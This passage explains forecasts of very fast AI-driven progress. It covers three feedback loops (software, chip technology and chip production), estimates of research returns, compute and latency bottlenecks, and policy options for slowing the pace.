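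They expect AI to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect the data they need from their own work. Chip research relies more on physical experiments and on skills that experts teach in person. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots. Each later loop would add to the earlier ones, so there are three likely forms of "intelligence explosion", their term for very fast AI-driven progress.

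| Loops in operation | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Total headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 13 |
| Software and chip technology | many months to print enough new chips | 75% | 19 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | years to build factories | 90% | 24, or 33 with all the sun's output |

The percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. For chips, the main evidence is that each doubling of research spending has brought roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Because this trend measures FLOP per dollar rather than FLOP per joule, it gives little information about how fast research could approach the Landauer limit. For production, Davidson and colleagues' estimate depends on robots that can build more robots.

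Progress may not pass smoothly from one loop to the next. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by about 3 OOMs and then slows, and further acceleration must wait for new chips and factories. In another, software gains 6 OOMs or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making. They also think effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day. At that rate, 13 OOMs would take about 43 days, less time than it now takes to train one leading model.

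### The returns to software research

The software loop is the most disputed, because it could run without any new chips. Eth and Davidson explain it with a simplified example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within eight months, so a physical limit would have to stop the process.

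The returns parameter r expresses the difference. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The table applies the formula to 13 OOMs of software progress, or 43 doublings, assuming that the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant.

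| r | Time for 13 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 85,000 years |
| 0.9 | 28 years |
| 1 | 3.6 years |
| 1.2 | 9 months |
| 3 | 2.7 months |

A modest error in r therefore changes the answer from months to decades or longer.

The available estimates fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The most relevant estimate is 1.4, for image recognition, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. It measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, and covers only the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for post-training and new capabilities, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

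Davidson and Houlden reach a median of 1.2 through a longer chain of adjustments. They start with 1.4, double it because more efficient training also produces smarter models, and raise it to 4 for post-training. They then lower it to account for less growth in experimental compute, the loss of new hardware scales to explore, and returns that worsen over time. Most of these factors are judgements, and several change the estimate by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 implies about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first.

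Their simulation starts with full automation of AI research, which they define as a 900-fold increase in research labour. This makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They hold compute constant and measure the result in years of recent AI progress, each equal to about one OOM of effective compute. Within a year, about 60 per cent of the simulations produce at least three years of progress, and about 20 per cent produce at least ten.

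Even a fast start would probably not use up the headroom, because in the model r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has used a sixth of its headroom, or less than 2 OOMs. Software still improves rapidly for a while, but each doubling takes longer than the last, and 4.6 times as long once software has used 90 per cent of the headroom. Davidson and Houlden chose the steady decline for simplicity and warn that it could be too fast or too slow.

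### Compute for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If progress depends on large experiments, millions of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

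The outcome depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1 and give the two inputs equal weight. In their formula, 900 times as much research labour produces 30 times as much research, before any allowance for duplicated work. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, research output relative to today would be

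1/(0.5/L + 0.5/C)

where L is labour and C is compute, both relative to today. If C stays at 1, even unlimited labour only doubles the output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu address this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). According to Tadepalli, estimates of the elasticity range from no substitution at all to easy substitution.

Compute could hold back research even if the elasticity isn't low. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill keep the elasticity at 1 but, according to a forum summary, give compute about two-thirds of the weight. With compute fixed, r falls to about a third of its apparent value and ends up below 1. The apparent value would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

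Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more tests on the same chips. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers might waste fewer experiments through bugs or poor design, and they could focus on fine-tuning and prompting, which need little compute.

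Reducing the compute needed for small experiments doesn't help with ideas that work only at full scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." But Davidson and Houlden point out that the number of full-scale experiments a company has enough compute to run hasn't risen much in the past either, because the largest models grew along with the supply of compute. Past software progress therefore didn't depend on running more and more full-scale experiments.

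Interviews give some support to the more optimistic view. AI 2027, a forecast of very fast AI progress, asked AI researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress. They expected a slowdown of about 40 per cent, whereas the simple formula would give 78 per cent if compute had two-thirds of the weight. But these answers are guesses, and a tenfold cut in compute is a much smaller change than a 900-fold increase in labour.

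Ho's February 2026 review adds two opposing corrections to estimates of r. Many estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, while his best guess is tenfold. Since r is a ratio of growth rates on a logarithmic scale, using his figure roughly doubles it. But past software gains depended partly on larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that without growth in compute, software would improve by only about half as many OOMs, which would halve r and nearly cancel the first correction.

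Ho leans against expecting an explosion because he expects compute to be a serious bottleneck. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce 5 OOMs of software progress in a year. He thinks more capable AI might find inventions that people have missed.

### Efficiency as the weak link

In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff even if AI can't do all of the research. This requires both efficiency and capability to improve, and neither can replace the other. Efficiency must rise fast enough to supply more AI labour from the same chips. Capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, must rise fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't stop progress from accelerating. Each has its own returns parameter, and both parameters must exceed 1.

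Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth to get 0.92 a year in natural log units, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to observe because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in its tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Excluding horizon growth that came from more compute, the central estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

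Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws from the input ranges. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. In another 37 per cent of draws, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. Acceleration is self-sustaining in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

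The efficiency range has an upper end of 7.5-fold a year, below Ho's central estimate of tenfold for training. If running costs fell tenfold a year, the efficiency returns would be about 2.7. But training and running efficiency can improve at different rates.

The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could make its result too optimistic. Two other assumptions could make it too pessimistic, namely that AI never automates the last human tasks and that superhuman research judgement only improves efficiency.

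### Signals within a training run

Training takes time however good the software is, because a network has to finish one update of its parameters before it starts the next. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a variant of their simulation, and the results hardly changed.

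Neither calculation includes the time signals take to travel between chips. Within an update, each layer of the network can't start until the previous one finishes. More chips allow each update to use more tokens, but beyond some number, extra tokens barely improve the update.

Suppose a network has 100 layers, data pass through them forwards and then backwards, and each layer takes at least 10 microseconds in each direction. An update then takes at least 2 milliseconds, so a 90-day run can fit in at most 3.9 billion updates. If each update can usefully process 4 million tokens, the run can use up to 1.6 × 10^16 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is about 7 × 10^31 FLOP.

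That is about 5 OOMs more than Grok 4 used, whereas better chips and more power on Earth could supply 11. The result is sensitive to the delay, the number of layers and the tokens per update, which are all illustrative assumptions. Halving the delay would quadruple the limit, because it would allow twice as many tokens and a network twice as large. New training methods might need fewer exchanges, and developers could use the remaining compute to train other models or run finished ones.

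Distance makes the problem worse, because light travels only 3 kilometres in 10 microseconds, so the chips have to be close together. A signal would take about 1,000 seconds to cross a shell of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the sun, so fewer than 8,000 crossings would fit into 90 days. The 9 OOMs gained by using the sun's full output could therefore be spread across a vast number of separate systems, but could not go to a single training run of the present kind.

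### Data, money and political choice

A shortage of data could also slow progress. Forethought argues in its newsletter that software progress means reaching the same capabilities with less compute and less data, so an explosion wouldn't need ever more data. This argument is weaker to the extent that past software gains came from better data. Experts or larger models had to produce some of that data, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that developers might need to spend significant compute to produce more.

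Money would probably limit AI's power use before land or sunlight did. Forethought estimates that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, so growing by 50 per cent a year from 17 gigawatts would cost about $220 billion in the first year. If hardware prices per watt and the world economy stayed the same, the yearly cost would reach a tenth of world output after about ten years. By then, AI's power use would have grown by only 1.7 of the 5 OOMs.

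Governments and companies could also decide to slow down. Eth and Davidson propose that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Companies could also promise not to exceed a set pace, such as five times the recent one, until they have specific safeguards in place. In Tadepalli's model, a cap on efficiency would be the most direct policy. At the central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 per cent would prevent self-sustaining acceleration. Enforcing such a cap would require efficiency measurements that outsiders don't have.

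The three loops would give governments different amounts of control. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, possibly within a single company. The chip technology loop would also depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chip production loop would involve mines, power stations and factories in many more countries, and any of those countries could refuse to take part or set conditions. Eth and Davidson describe a possible response similar to that in the COVID pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as they fell. Repeated adjustments could keep AI progress close to a steady exponential rate, even if it would otherwise speed up or die away.
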